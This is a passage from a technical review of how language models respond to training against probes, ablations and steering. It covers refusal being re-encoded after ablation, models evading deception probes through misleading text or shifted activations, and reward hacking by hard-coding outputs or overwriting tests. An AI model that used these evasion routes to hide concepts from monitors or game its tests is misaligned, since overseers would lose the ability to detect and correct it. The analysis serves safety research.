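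A comparison run ablated only the newest direction in each round, so the model could still use earlier ones during training. Ablating all ten directions in that model raised the rate of harmful answers to 97%. The search had found ten directions in both runs, but only the run that ablated all the previous directions produced a replacement that could work without the ten.

Refusing everything is an easier way to fit the refusal data, and it requires no concept of harm. Coalson and Hong discouraged this by also training the model to stay close to its original answers on harmless prompts. When they gave this goal no weight, Gemma-2-2B complied with only 40.8% of harmless requests, compared with 94.5% when the goal had a high weight. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), which ablates the refusal direction at random during training, also reports excessive refusals when the ablation is too frequent.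 These results agree with Nanda's argument about the path of least resistance, but training found an alternative that the developers didn't want.

### Fine-tuning after the edit

Yu and colleagues, like Coalson and Hong, deliberately rewarded the behaviour they were ablating. Ordinary fine-tuning can have a similar effect by accident, as when refusal returned in the edited models of Glass and colleagues. Training changed the weights 2.9 times as much along the old direction as along random directions, so it had not avoided the old direction. But across 20 runs, the recovery of behaviour did not correlate significantly with the recovery of strength along that direction (r = 0.23, p = 0.32).

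If behaviour returns because the training data reward it, an edit should last longer when training on the data doesn't counteract it. The study's second edit, which shortened answers, partly supports this. It cut the average answer from 107.8 to 60.7 tokens, and supervised fine-tuning raised the average only to 68.6. The dataset contained refusals but comparatively few examples that directly contradicted short answers.

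Results varied widely between models. The three Llama models fully kept their short answers, but SOLAR-10.7B went from 72 tokens back to 128, about its original length, and regained all of its refusals. Qwen3-14B lost much of both edits. Something about these two models is a more likely cause than the
kind of edit they received. Their refusal edit had only weakened the direction instead of removing it, which might have made refusal easier to restore, but they also lost the brevity edit, which was the same kind in all five models. Glass and colleagues used only one supervised dataset and did not vary the number of refusals in it, so they established the relationship between demand and recovery only roughly.

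The results also don't establish that the models re-encoded refusal. Ablating the original direction again after fine-tuning would test this. If refusal survived, it would no longer depend on that direction. Glass and colleagues expect refusal to survive but did not run the test.

### What probes find after re-encoding

In the two-coordinate model, the final activation under ablation, (2, 2), can mean either a harmless replacement or re-encoding, and most probe readings don't distinguish them:

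| What coordinate 2 carries | Frozen probe, before the edit | Frozen probe, after the edit | Fresh probe, before the edit | Fresh probe, after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| harmless solution | 2 | 0 | finds the old copy | finds nothing |
| the concept, re-encoded | 2 | 0 | finds both copies | finds the new copy |

The frozen probe gives the same readings whether or not the model has re-encoded the concept. A new probe fitted to the unedited activations can't distinguish the two cases either, because it finds the original copy in both. To detect re-encoding, a developer has to fit a new probe to the edited activations, then ablate whatever it finds to check that the behaviour depends on it.

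This check is more likely to work after ablation than after a penalty, because ablation does not reward encodings that are hard to read. Suppose a third coordinate can also carry the concept and is as easy to learn as the second, and the frozen probe partly reads coordinate 2, with score s = h1 + 0.5 · h2. If we ablate coordinate 1, training from (2, 0, 0) raises the other two coordinates equally, to 1 each, and the frozen probe still reads 0.5 after the edit. If we instead add a penalty of 0.1 · max(s, 0), training ends near (0, 0, 2), where the probe reads zero, because only coordinate 3 can carry the concept without raising the score.

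Coalson and Hong's measurements on Llama-3-8B are consistent with this for the first five directions they found. After ten rounds of training, the activations on harmful prompts still had an average cosine similarity of 0.07 to 0.08 with these directions, compared with at most 0.03 on harmless prompts. Training had not eliminated the directions that the edit removed, as one would expect if the edit blocks the gradient along them.

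The last five directions had a similarity of about zero on all prompts. Coalson and Hong suspect that the later rounds led the model to encode refusal nonlinearly, which a linear probe could miss even though the loss never included a probe. The model still refused after all ten directions were removed, so the search had not found everything that sustained refusal. That persistence is an advantage for refusal, but if the data had required deception, the same procedure could have produced a model that still deceived after its developers had ablated every direction they knew about.

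## Indirect selection through rewards and triggered edits

Ablation and steering keep the detector out of the loss. Developers can also include the detector's score in the reinforcement learning reward, which indirectly selects for outputs that score low instead of applying direct pressure. An edit can cause the same selection if a detector decides when to apply it.

### The two terms of the gradient

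Suppose a model with weights θ gives answer y to a prompt with probability π(y). The answer earns a task reward R(y), from which the developer subtracts λ times the probe's score s(y, θ). The score depends on the weights as well as the answer, because the probe reads the activations that the model computes on that answer. Training tries to maximize the average reward, summed over all possible answers:

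J = Σ π(y) · [R(y) − λs(y, θ)]

Both π and s change with θ, so the product rule gives two terms. Because ∇π(y) = π(y)∇log π(y), both are averages over the answers the model samples:

∇J = E[(R(y) − λs(y, θ)) · ∇log π(y)] − λE[∇s(y, θ)]

The first term makes an answer more or less likely depending on its reward. The second term lowers the score of a given answer by changing the activations behind it, which is the direct pressure a score penalty exerts. Fel and colleagues derive the same two terms and point out that detaching the score from backpropagation removes the second. Policy-gradient methods, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, compute only the first term because they treat the reward as a fixed number attached to a finished answer. Training therefore does not follow the true gradient of J.

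Suppose the two-coordinate model samples its output as h1 + h2 plus random noise, the task reward is minus the task loss, and training starts at (2, 0). The probe reads h1, which is 2 whatever output the model samples, so the penalty lowers every reward by the same amount and favors no output over another. Apart from sampling noise, the activation stays at (2, 0). If the training code also computed the second term, h1 would receive an extra push of −λ and the model would move to (0, 2), as it did under the score penalty.

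The same holds in a large model. At each training step the model has one set of weights, so a given text has one set of activations and one score. Training can compare the rewards of two texts, but not of two ways of representing the same text.

### Two equally good answers

Selection returns when answers earn different rewards. Suppose answers A and B both earn a task reward of 1, but only A triggers the probe. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same prompt and computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from that answer's reward. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely.

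| Intervention | Reward of A | Reward of B | Advantage of A | Advantage of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 0.5 when the probe fires | 0.5 | 1 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Edit that is always on | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Edit triggered by the probe | 0.6 | 1 | −0.2 | +0.2 |

An edit that is always on affects both answers. Even if it lowered each answer's reward by 0.3, both advantages would still be zero. The triggered edit affects only A, and here it makes A a worse answer, with a reward of 0.6. The reward now depends on the probe's score through the trigger, even though nobody added the score to the reward. The resulting pressure is 80% as strong as the penalty's.

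GRPO usually also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which removes this difference. The standard deviation is 0.25 in the first row and 0.2 in the third, so the advantages become −1 and +1 in both. A trigger that lowered A's reward by only 0.01 would have the same effect in this group. In practice, answers also differ in task reward, so such a small reduction would matter less.

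The advantage of B is the same whether B is an honest answer or a cheat that the probe misses. *From Rebound to Remedy* tries to avoid rewarding low probe scores by penalizing only answers that score above the group's average. But in the first row of the table, only A is penalized, and B still gains 0.25 because the penalty lowers the group's average reward.

### A coding task where cheating pays

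*The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque et al.) proves that policy-gradient training puts no direct pressure on the activations. The probe penalty changes only the number that multiplies ∇log π(y), so no gradient passes through the probe.

The next experiment used a task where cheating arises naturally. The model has to write a Python function and can see the test that will grade it. Longer answers receive less reward, so the model gets the most reward by hard-coding the expected result instead of solving the problem. A deception probe is applied to the model's activations, and its score reduces the reward.

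Training can produce an honest model, a model that evades the probe in one of two ways, or a model that cheats openly while the probe keeps firing. Open cheating can persist if the penalty is smaller than the reward from cheating. In the first kind of evasion, an obfuscated policy, the model writes deceptive text that the probe misjudges, typically text that includes a justification for the cheating. In the second, obfuscated activations, the text is deceptive and the model's representation has changed so that the probe no longer fires. These correspond to Wong and colleagues' semantic evasion and representation evasion, respectively.

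The penalty encouraged only obfuscated policies. By the end of training, answers from these policies often scored lower on the probe than honest answers. A penalty that grows with the score could produce this, because an answer gains by scoring lower than the rest of its group even if the whole group already scores low.

For all four models studied, training was more likely to produce an honest model with a larger penalty coefficient λ or a stronger KL penalty. The KL penalty lowers the reward when the model's answers become much more or less likely than they were in the original model. With both settings high enough, the models stayed honest and passed all the tests as often as models that had no incentive to cheat.

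The earlier formula for the ideal model, which multiplies an answer's original probability by exp(reward/β), helps explain why the second setting matters. Suppose an evasive answer is 1,000 times less likely than an honest one in the original model, but earns 0.5 more. In the ideal model, the evasive answer is then exp(0.5/β)/1000 times as likely as the honest one:

| KL weight β | Evasive answers per honest answer |
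|---|---|
| 0.05 | 22 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 0.01 |

Increasing λ lowers the reward for cheats that the probe catches, but not for those it misses completely. The KL penalty discourages even the missed cheats, as long as the original model would rarely have written them.

### Would more training reach the same end?

Critics object that reinforcement learning was invented to optimize quantities without a usable gradient, and does so successfully, so moving the probe from the loss to the reward only slows evasion. Slower training may not help, because it also takes longer to stop the cheating, which gives the model more time to come across answers that the probe misses. A probe that misses one lie in 10,000 answers would be exceptionally good, but reinforcement learning regularly finds answers that rare.

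Even a small run, with 256 answers per step and 200 steps, samples 51,200 answers, so an answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would turn up about five times. If the other 15 answers in its group all earn the same lower reward, its normalized advantage is √15, or about 3.9. Each time it appears, training therefore pushes the model strongly toward repeating it.

Defenders reply that the reward optimizes outputs, not activations, so policy-gradient training can reinforce evasive text but provides no incentive to rotate the activations if the text stays the same.

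Critics are right that longer training will produce more evasive text, although, as defenders say, the reward does not favour a change in representation for its own sake. A KL penalty also weakens the critics' objection, because its coefficient β affects where training ends as well as how fast it gets there. But a developer who lowers β to allow larger gains in capability also makes evasive answers more likely.

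Training can teach a model to evade a monitor by changing its text or its internal representations, and the difference matters. Another monitor can still catch evasive text, but Wong and colleagues warn that a changed representation may break other interpretability tools without any visible sign in the answers. The two kinds of evasion can't be separated completely, because every update that makes a text more likely changes weights that affect other activations. In an earlier experiment by Gupta and Jenner, where no honest output earned a high reward, part of the evasion came from changed activations.

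### Drift with and without a penalty

Reinforcement learning can also defeat a probe through representation drift alone. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, ordinary reinforcement learning on the coding task lowered the AUC of off-domain deception probes, trained on other kinds of deception, from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. A value below 0.5 means the probe tends to rate honest code as more deceptive than hard-coded answers. Refitting the probes to the trained model on the same off-domain examples didn't help.

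A new probe trained on examples from the coding task still reached an AUC of 1.00, so the model still distinguished hard-coded answers from honest ones but no longer represented hard-coded answers as deceptive in the general sense. Its stated views moved the same way, with the share of responses endorsing hard-coding as acceptable rising from 10–40% before training to 45–65% afterwards. Adding the probe penalty did not increase the drift.

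The size of the drift seems to depend on the task and on which layer the probe reads. The concept directions in *From Rebound to Remedy* hardly moved. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked a fixed set of features through 13 checkpoints of GRPO training and found that about ten features accounted for most of the change. The largest change in a feature's average activation was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, so drift might have affected a probe at an early layer less.

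Wong and colleagues found more worrying results when they trained Qwen3-4B on coding problems with a loophole that let it overwrite its own tests. They repeated each setting ten times. In every setting where a probe's score lowered the reward, the model first learned to write text that the probe misjudged. Once cheating was common, the probe also scored the same text lower in the trained model than in the original. They conclude that an ordinary reward penalty is enough to cause representation evasion, which contradicts the finding that a penalty adds nothing to drift.

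Two comparisons suggest that the penalty contributed to the drift. The drift was larger when the penalty made up more of the reward, although that correlation was weak (r = −0.24, about 6% of the variation). The drift disappeared when the probe was used for screening, which drops flagged answers from the update instead of penalizing them. The screened models still learned to cheat through misleading text, so cheating alone did not cause the drift.

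This is consistent with the proof, which rules out a gradient through the probe but not side effects. When training makes low-scoring text more likely, it probably strengthens the internal features that produce such text. If the probe also reads those features, its score can drop even on unchanged text. A stronger penalty would then cause more drift without directly rewarding it. The experiments don't test this explanation, and they cover only one model.

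Drift also appeared in runs where a probe largely prevented cheating. Wong and colleagues trained the probe on examples from three unmonitored runs, then used its score as a penalty. The score did not drift when they repeated those three runs, but it fell by 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1 in seven runs with the training data in a different order. Drift therefore doesn't show that the unwanted behaviour has survived.

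### Scoring text with a frozen copy

Drift can affect the reward if the probe reads the model being trained. Suppose an honest answer gets a reward of 1 and a cheat gets 1.2, which the probe's penalty of 0.5 lowers to 0.7. If drift reduces the penalty to 0.1, the cheat gets 1.1 and training begins to reinforce it, even though the reward did not favour the drift itself.

A frozen copy of the original model prevents this. The copy processes the answer, and the probe scores the copy's activations. The score becomes s(y, θ₀), where θ₀ are the original weights, so it depends only on the text. The second term of the gradient is zero, and changes in the trained model's activations can affect the reward only by changing the text. Text that misleads the probe can still receive a higher reward.

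Goodfire used this arrangement to reduce hallucinations in Gemma-3-12B. One set of probes flagged claims that the model had probably made up. The model then kept, retracted or corrected each flagged claim, and two more probes scored the retractions and corrections from the frozen copy's activations. To reduce the reward for misleading text, Goodfire also multiplied the probe's score by the original model's ratings of whether the answer was readable and on topic.

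The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Training the weights accounted for 10 points of that reduction, measured without inserted corrections. Inserting corrections into the text as the model wrote made it more cautious, which contributed another 35 points, and the corrections themselves contributed the remaining 13. Each correction was the best of 32 attempts.

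After training, the reward probes selected corrections about as well using the trained model's activations as using the frozen copy's. The comparison used one 360-step run, and Goodfire acknowledges that further training might change the result. The task also offered an easy honest option, since a model can retract a claim without knowing the right answer, whereas the honest option in the coding tasks was to solve a hard problem.

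Later experiments by Fel and colleagues support the same conclusion. When they used reinforcement learning to suppress cheating, the original probe remained largely reliable if gradients could not pass through its score, but became much less accurate if they could, even when the cheating stopped. In a separate test on harmful answers, rewards from a frozen copy reduced harmfulness more than rewards from probes they kept updating, at the same level of usefulness, and left the trained model easier to monitor.

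### Penalizing or dropping flagged answers

ariaw, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, compared several defences against reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing the intended task. Their benchmark was an earlier version of the coding task that Wong and colleagues used. A correct program earned 3 points and a correctly formatted one 0.5, but the model could also earn the full 3.5 by replacing the test function with one that always passes. Qwen3-4B tried this in 0.09% of its answers before training. Without a defence, it discovered the loophole within about 80–100 steps and ended up exploiting it 79% of the time.

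A probe penalty reduced the cheating rate to 0% in all three runs, although the probe classified only 80% of answers correctly during training. A simulated monitor with 90% accuracy and random errors did worse. The cheating rate averaged 15%, and cheating took over in one run. The probe may have done better because it detected early signs of cheating, but this is a guess.

The failed run shows that a penalty can fail without any evasion. The penalty was 3, so a detected cheat earned 0.5 and an undetected one 3.5. With 90% detection, cheating earned on average

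0.9 · 0.5 + 0.1 · 3.5 = 0.8

which was more than the 0.5 for an honest attempt that failed. Most honest attempts did fail, so training reinforced cheating even though the monitor caught nine cheats in ten. A penalty of 4 would have lowered the average to −0.1, but it would also have punished wrongly flagged answers more heavily.

Screening avoids that punishment, but it also removes the push away from cheating. In the example with two answers, dropping A leaves B alone with an advantage of zero. If the group contains a failed answer too, B has a positive advantage, even if B is a cheat that the probe missed. One of the three runs that screened with the probe ended in cheating. By then the probe was flagging more than half of all answers, so the few cheats it missed dominated each update.

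Across all the runs that ended in cheating, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 points during training, while in the others it fell only slightly or improved. That fits indirect selection, but too few runs ended in cheating to be sure.

The larger study by Wong and colleagues had less encouraging results for probes. They trained their standard probe on data from outside the coding task, and most runs that used it as a penalty still ended in cheating. Stronger penalties suppressed cheating better but caused more drift. With the strongest penalty, which doubled the weight and grew with the probe's score, the model collapsed into giving only wrong answers in 40% of runs.

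Without a monitor, 60% of runs on the easiest dataset ended in cheating, compared with 100% on the hardest. This supports Nanda's point that training produces acceptable behavior when that behavior is easy enough to reach.

### Edits that a detector triggers

None of the defences in *Steering RL Training* edits activations, despite the title. *From Rebound to Remedy* includes such an edit in a similar coding task. While the model wrote its answers, the edit removed the component of its activations along a "shortcut" direction, but only where that component was positive. The paper compares this with ways of lowering the reward, and measures how often each trained model cheated when it could still rewrite its tests:

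| Intervention during training | Phi-4-mini | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 78.9% |
| Triggered edit | 72.3% | 53.4% |
| Penalty from an external language model | 31.6% | 23.6% |
| Shortcut score subtracted from the reward | 64.8% | 47.8% |
| Shortcut score scales the reward down | 24.9% | 15.1% |

The description of the last two methods must contain a mistake. It places the score at the last token of the prompt, where every answer to the same prompt would have the same score, so the penalty would cancel out. The score presumably comes from the answers.

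The paper suggests the edit had a weak effect because the model's weights were free to route around the blocked direction. The edit acted while the model generated answers, and a simpler possible explanation is that the weight updates then used unedited activations. In that case, nothing would have blocked the gradient along the shortcut direction, and training would have taught the unedited model to reproduce whatever cheats the edited model still wrote. Hack rates alone can't distinguish these explanations, so the result is weak evidence about ablation in general.

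Triggered edits are attractive because they leave most activations alone. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, used activation capping, which acts only when the reading along v exceeds a threshold τ:

h′ = h − max(0, ⟨h, v⟩ − τ)v

The cap lowers any reading above τ to τ and leaves lower readings unchanged. Meek and colleagues applied it only to a finished model, so it could not influence training. If it were applied during training, the model would receive the ordinary task gradient when the reading was below τ, but the gradient along v would be zero when the reading was above τ, as it is when ablation sets the reading to a constant.

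A cap has no jump at the threshold, whereas a trigger that removes the whole component does. Take the two-coordinate model with h2 = 1 and τ = 1, and compare readings just below and just above the threshold:

| Reading h1 | Output with a cap | Loss with a cap | Output with triggered ablation | Loss with triggered ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.005 | 1.9 | 0.005 |
| 1.1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

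With triggered ablation, lowering the reading from 1.1 to 0.9 reduces the loss by 0.495. The gradient at 1.1 doesn't reflect this reduction, because the whole drop happens at the threshold. Reinforcement learning can still find it by sampling answers on both sides of the threshold and comparing their rewards. With the cap, the lower reading slightly increases the loss, so moving below the threshold has no benefit.

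An edit that is always on can also favour some answers over others, if they depend on the concept to different degrees. Suppose removing the concept costs A 0.4 and B nothing. Add a third answer, C, which needs the concept as much as A does but keeps its reading below the threshold:

| Edit | Advantage of A | Advantage of B | Advantage of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on | −0.13 | +0.27 | −0.13 |
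| Triggered | −0.27 | +0.13 | +0.13 |

Training favours answers that don't use the concept if the edit is always on. If the edit is applied only when a detector fires, training favours answers that use the concept undetected just as much as answers that don't use it. Neither edit would affect an answer if the model represented the concept along a different direction.

A developer who wants to edit only some of the time could base the trigger on the prompt instead of the answer. All answers in a group share a prompt, so they would all receive the same edit, and no answer could gain by avoiding it. Some evidence suggests that acting on the prompt also works well against reward hacking. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* found that steering activations on the prompt gave better combinations of hack rate and accuracy than steering them on the response. A KL penalty on the prompt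 alone kept hack rates below 3% in three tasks where ordinary training produced rates of up to 100%.

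## Choosing between runs and repeating the edit

Developers usually train a model more than once. They try several random seeds, save checkpoints, and compare layers, directions and steering strengths. If they use a probe to choose between the results, they select for a low probe score, even though the probe isn't part of the loss or the reward.

A reward can only favour some texts over others, but choosing between finished models can also favour different activations behind exactly the same text. A developer who keeps the model with the lower score may just be keeping the one that represents the concept where the probe doesn't read it.

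### Picking the lowest score

In the two-coordinate model, ordinary training raises both coordinates equally, so any initial difference between them remains. A run that starts at (0.2, −0.2) ends at (1.2, 0.8), and one that starts at (−0.2, 0.2) ends at (0.8, 1.2). Both models output 2 with zero loss, but the probe reads 1.2 in the first and 0.8 in the second. If coordinate 2 carries the re-encoded concept, both outputs depend entirely on the concept, so choosing the second model only lowers the probe's reading.

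With few runs the effect is small. Suppose random starts spread the final readings around 1 in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1:

| Runs compared | Lowest reading, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.68 |

The score penalty reduced the reading from 2 to 0 in 158 steps of a single run. Choosing one of n runs conveys at most log₂ n bits of information about the probe, or three bits for eight runs, while a gradient supplies a separate number for every weight at every step.

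Selection becomes much stronger when each choice builds on the last. Suppose the developer continues training five copies of the chosen model and again keeps the one with the lowest reading. If each copy's reading moves at random with the same standard deviation of 0.1, each round lowers the reading by about 0.12. Nine rounds, or 45 short runs, bring it from 1 to slightly below zero. A thousand independent runs would almost never produce a reading that low.

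Choosing directions with a probe can go wrong even without training. A developer who picks the edit that most reduces what the probe detects will always choose the probe's own direction w over the concept direction v, because ablating w gives every input the same score. In the small classifier that Fel and colleagues studied, ablating w left most of the unwanted feature in place.

Choosing a steering strength by its reading has a similar problem. In the two-coordinate model, steering from (0, 0) leaves a final reading of 1 − α/2, so the strongest steering tried always gives the lowest reading. Stopping once the reading matches the original model's could be too early, since Grant and colleagues' steered model had a lower reading than the original and still gave evil answers.

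Developers can avoid these problems by choosing directions and checkpoints based on the model's behaviour. *Beyond Surface Alignment* picks a refusal direction that makes the model refuse harmless requests when added and answer harmful ones when removed. A direction that affects only a probe's output would fail both tests. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, the ETH group took the checkpoint with the least harmful answers among those that kept at least 95% of the original model's usefulness, and only then fitted new probes to it. The probe used in training had already shaped those checkpoints through the loss, but the group did not use it to choose between them.

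If a developer uses a probe to choose between runs, that probe's reading on the chosen model is biased downwards. In the table, the best of five runs has a reading of 0.88 when a typical run has a reading of 1, even if the runs are equally bad. To get a fair reading, the developer needs a detector that wasn't used to make the choice and doesn't share the first one's errors.

### What passing a test is worth

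An example from an online debate about misalignment tests shows how filtering can work where a penalty fails. Suppose 10% of a developer's training ideas produce aligned models, meaning models that do what their developers intend, and a test classifies both aligned and misaligned models correctly 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 models trained on randomly chosen ideas, 100 are aligned, and 90 of those pass. Of the 900 misaligned models, 90 also pass. A model that passes therefore has a 90/180, or 50%, chance of being aligned. The developer has to train between five and six models, on average, to find one that passes.

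Now suppose the developer adds a term to the loss that penalizes failing the test. The example assumes that every misaligned model that fails is very close, in its weights, to a misaligned model that passes. Training only has to move the weights that short distance, so nearly all the models pass and only 10% of them are aligned. The 50% follows from Bayes' rule, because discarding models doesn't change what any idea produces. The 10% was offered only as an intuition about gradient descent.

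The calculation also depends on taking the first model that passes. Suppose instead that the developer trains many models and keeps the one with the lowest score. If one run in 100 gives a misaligned model that scores lower than all the others, the developer ends up with such a model about 5% of the time with five runs and 63% of the time with 100. In practice, developers also use the scores of earlier runs to decide what to try next, which is closer to optimization than random draws are. The example's author acknowledges this but points out that overfitting to validation data, which developers use to compare models, is usually a much smaller problem than overfitting to training data.

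Filtering helps much less when alignment is rare and the test is weak. If 1% of ideas produce an aligned model, and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the probability that a model is aligned from 1% to about 2%.

A published reply disputes the rule that developers should always keep a test out of training. It starts from Bayes' rule in terms of odds:

odds after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models)

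In the example, filtering gives odds of 1/9 × 9 = 1, or a 50% chance that the model is aligned. Training on the test changes both factors. It probably makes the test less informative, but it may also raise the share of aligned models, especially if it acts early, before the model can pass the test deceptively. If it raised that share to 60% and made the test worthless, the developer would get an aligned model 60% of the time, compared with 50% from filtering. The reply offers no experiment to show whether training on a test can have this effect.

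The reply also doubts that the ideas are independent, since the same community comes up with all of them. Suppose it is equally likely that 20% of the ideas work and that none do. The first model still has a 10% chance of being aligned, and if it passes, that chance still rises to 50%. But if ten models in a row have failed, the developer should suspect that none of the ideas work. If the eleventh model then passes, it has only about a 19% chance of being aligned.

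Developers also select among methods. *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that a detector for misalignment lets researchers study remedies by iterating, or even training, against it, and that this is more useful the more robust the detector is. A critic in a related discussion replied that researchers mostly won't know whether they have made progress or only trained away the signal. Comparing three methods with a probe is much like comparing three runs. But if a field spends years building on the methods that score well and discarding the rest, its choices accumulate like the nine rounds above, even though no single researcher has optimized very hard.

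All the probabilities in this debate are assumptions. To apply the calculation to a probe, a developer would need to know how often training produces a model that hides the concept and how often the probe misses such a model.

### Fitting and ablating in rounds

A developer who finds that a concept has survived ablation will want to ablate it again. After training with the first direction ablated, they would fit a second direction to the edited activations and ablate both as training continues.

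Suppose first that the task needs the concept and nothing harmless can replace it. Besides coordinate 1, let the concept fit on coordinate 2, less easily on coordinate 3, and least easily in a nonlinear encoding that no linear probe can read:

| Round | Ablated | Where training mostly puts the concept | What a new linear probe finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | coordinate 1 | coordinate 2 | coordinate 2 |
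| 2 | coordinates 1 and 2 | coordinate 3 | coordinate 3 |
| 3 | coordinates 1, 2 and 3 | the nonlinear encoding | nothing |

Each ablation removes most of the output again, so the task loss keeps rewarding the model for learning another copy. Only a copy that the fitting method cannot find survives. This happens even though no loss contained a probe and training did not optimize for unreadable encodings, because the developer removed the readable ones.

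A product code is one such encoding, and Fel and colleagues use it to explain how a concept can stop being linearly readable while a model still uses it. In a simple version, let c be 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, and r be 1 or −1 at random. The model writes r on one coordinate and c · r on another. Both coordinates average zero whether or not the concept is present, and every linear score has an AUC of 0.5. But multiplying the two coordinates gives c · r² = c, so a later nonlinear layer can recover the concept exactly.

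The rounds go differently if a harmless solution fits the data. As before, let the harmless solution be twice as easy to strengthen as re-encoding, so that it supplies 80% of whatever is missing, and let each new encoding be as easy as the last:

| After round | Harmless part of the output | Concept's part | Loss when the next ablation begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 1.92 | 0.08 | 0.003 |
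| 3 | 1.984 | 0.016 | 0.0001 |

Each round shrinks the concept's part to a fifth of its previous size because ablation never removes the harmless part. If re-encoding is ten times harder than the harmless solution, the concept supplies only about 1% of the output after the first round, and the developer can stop there.

In both cases the new linear probe eventually finds next to nothing, so the developer can't tell from the probe alone which has happened. The rise in the loss at each new ablation is more informative. The loss returns to about 2 every time if there is no harmless solution, but rises less each round if there is one. A developer should be suspicious if each ablation raised the loss a lot until the probe suddenly found next to nothing.

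The result also depends on whether the developer keeps the earlier ablations in place. After one round in the two-coordinate model, the activation is (2, 2). If the developer then ablates only coordinate 2, the old copy on coordinate 1 reaches the output again. The output is 2, so the loss is zero and the model has nothing to learn. This is probably why Coalson and Hong's comparison run, which ablated only the newest direction in each round, remained so dependent on the ten directions together.

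Fitting the direction on the unedited activations also captures both copies. At (2, 2), the average difference between activations with and without the concept points equally along both coordinates, so ablating that one direction removes both contributions. Yu and colleagues refitted their refusal direction this way, each time from 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, however, the refitted direction became so unstable during fine-tuning that it often failed the two behavioural tests, and a fixed direction computed beforehand worked well enough.

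Coalson and Hong's ten-round experiment is the closest measurement of the full procedure with the encoder in training. Their data rewarded refusal throughout, so they tested only the case in which the task rewards the concept. Refusal survived. They suspected that it had become nonlinear in the later rounds, which fits the table above, but they did not establish this. For the case with a harmless solution, the evidence is arithmetic and single-round experiments such as CAFT.

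### Nullspace projection

Repeated removal has a formal precedent in fairness research. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection for removing attributes such as gender from vectors that represent text. They train a linear classifier with weights W to predict the attribute, then find the projection P onto its nullspace, the set of vectors that W maps to zero. For every vector x this gives

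W(Px) = 0

so the classifier learns nothing from the projected vectors. They then train a second classifier on those vectors, project again, and continue until no linear classifier does better than guessing. Each new classifier's direction is perpendicular to all the earlier ones, so with a two-valued attribute each round removes at most one dimension and never restores what an earlier round removed.

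In a test on word vectors, which represent each word as a point in space, a linear classifier at first perfectly separated 7,500 words with a male bias from 7,500 with a female bias. After 35 rounds of editing, its accuracy was 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. Another kind of nonlinear classifier did no better than chance on the same vectors, so a concept can remain even when a nonlinear classifier fails to detect it.

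Removing learned directions erased more information than removing hand-picked ones. Linear accuracy was 54.4% after ten rounds with learned directions, compared with 80.7% after removing ten directions defined by pairs such as "woman" and "man". A developer who chooses directions by intuition will leave a good deal of information that a probe can find and training can use.

The number of rounds is a poor measure of how many separate copies of a concept a model holds. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) obtained comparable protection against linear classifiers with a single projection, along the difference between the group averages, and disturbed the rest of the space less. One copy can take two rounds if the classifier's direction doesn't quite match the concept's. If the concept lies along v = 0.8w + 0.6u, where w is the classifier's direction and u is perpendicular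 to it, removing w leaves 0.6u, which the next classifier can detect. Some of the directions a developer finds in later rounds may be leftovers of this kind rather than copies the model re-encoded.

Fitting a nonlinear probe moves the limit further out. *Shielded Representations* (2023) replaces the single projection with a step that differs from vector to vector:

h′ = h − f(h)∇f(h) / ‖∇f(h)‖²

Here f(h) is the log-odds the probe gives the attribute, so the step moves h toward the boundary where the probe gives even odds. With a linear probe, the step lands exactly on the boundary. The steps don't remove dimensions, so repeating them doesn't use up the whole space, as repeated linear projections eventually would. But the method still targets only what its own probe can detect.

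The precedent differs from repeated ablation because Ravfogel and colleagues freeze the network and retrain only the final linear layer on the projected vectors, so no earlier layer can learn to encode the attribute elsewhere. The gender information that the small neural network found must have been in the word vectors from the start. In a model that is still training, the developer has to deal with both existing information and whatever training adds in response to the edits. A projection that works on a finished model may therefore fail after a few hundred more training steps.

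### Refitting a penalized probe

Penalizing a probe that the developer keeps refitting can have the same result as repeated ablation. Each refit finds the concept's current encoding, and the penalty then pushes the concept out of it. Once the concept remains only in an encoding that the probe family cannot read, the penalty drops to zero and training can settle. If a harmless solution exists, it gains at each step, as it does under repeated ablation, and by the same 80% in the small model.

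The two procedures differ when the model represents a concept without using it, as when the résumé screener encodes an applicant's gender but ignores it. Ablating gender leaves the screener's task loss unchanged, so training doesn't push the model to encode gender elsewhere, however often the developer repeats the edit. A refitted penalty keeps pushing the model to make gender unreadable, because each new probe that detects gender raises the loss again.

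Neel Nanda considers refitted probes more worrying than frozen ones for this reason. He expects that retraining a probe during training, say every 100 steps, would produce models whose representations are hard to probe, and could break other interpretability tools too. If the probe stays frozen during training, a developer can probably fit a new one afterward that works. He also thinks refitting would probably make the penalty more effective, so developers will be tempted to do it.

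A commenter objected that this conclusion doesn't follow. Penalizing a probe can have three outcomes: the behaviour improves and the representation doesn't move, the representation moves but a new probe finds it, or it moves where no new probe of that kind can find it. Seeing the second outcome once isn't evidence that the third will come next. If the representation has moved to another linear direction, it will probably do so again, and the developer takes the same risk as before. Nanda answered that repeatedly refitting the probe puts far more optimization pressure on whether the concept can be probed at all.

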